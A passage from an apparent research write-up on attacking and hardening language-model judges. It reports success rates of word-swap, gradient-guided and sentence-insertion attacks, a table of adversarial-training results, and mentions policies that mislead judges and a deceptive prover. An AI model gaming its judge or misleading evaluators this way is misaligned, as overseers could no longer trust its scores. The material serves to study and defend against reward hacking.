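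Training includes slightly altered copies of each answer and penalizes the judge for scoring a copy higher than the original. The table shows how often attacks succeed against a judge with 3 billion weights. The attack in the second column makes crude changes to letters and words, the one in the third uses the judge's gradients to choose replacements, and the one in the fourth uses plausible words generated by a language model.

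| Judge trained against | Crude edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible word swaps | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.3% |
| Crude edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.8% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.0% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| A combination | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

Each kind of training helped most against its own attack. The combination also included small changes to the judge's internal representation of the words, chosen to increase the judge's error. It matched or beat the specialised versions on three of the four attacks. But none of the training did much to stop the plausible word swaps, which still succeeded 97% of the time against the combined judge, though they took an average of 83 steps instead of 49. Tamber and colleagues deliberately allowed so many steps because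 weaker attacks make every judge look safer than it is.

The success rates measure the judge's errors only if a rejected answer is still worse after dozens of changes. If a word swap turned a wrong answer of 140 into the correct 144, the judge would be right to raise the score, but the swap would still count as a successful attack. Some of the 97% may therefore not be errors by the judge.

The researchers also compared a policy trained against an 8-billion-parameter version of the combined judge with one trained against an ordinary judge. Google's Gemini 3 Flash preferred the first policy's answers 46.3% of the time and the second's 42.6%, with the rest tied. With a stronger KL penalty, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%. These differences are small but statistically significant, and the first policy also moved less from its starting point. Because Gemini is also a language model, a policy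 that had learned to mislead language models in general could still have done well in this comparison, as in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

None of the four attacks writes an answer from scratch, so they can't produce a fluent proof built around a false lemma, as a policy in training can. The deceptive prover's paint calculation is a small example of the kind of error these tests would miss.
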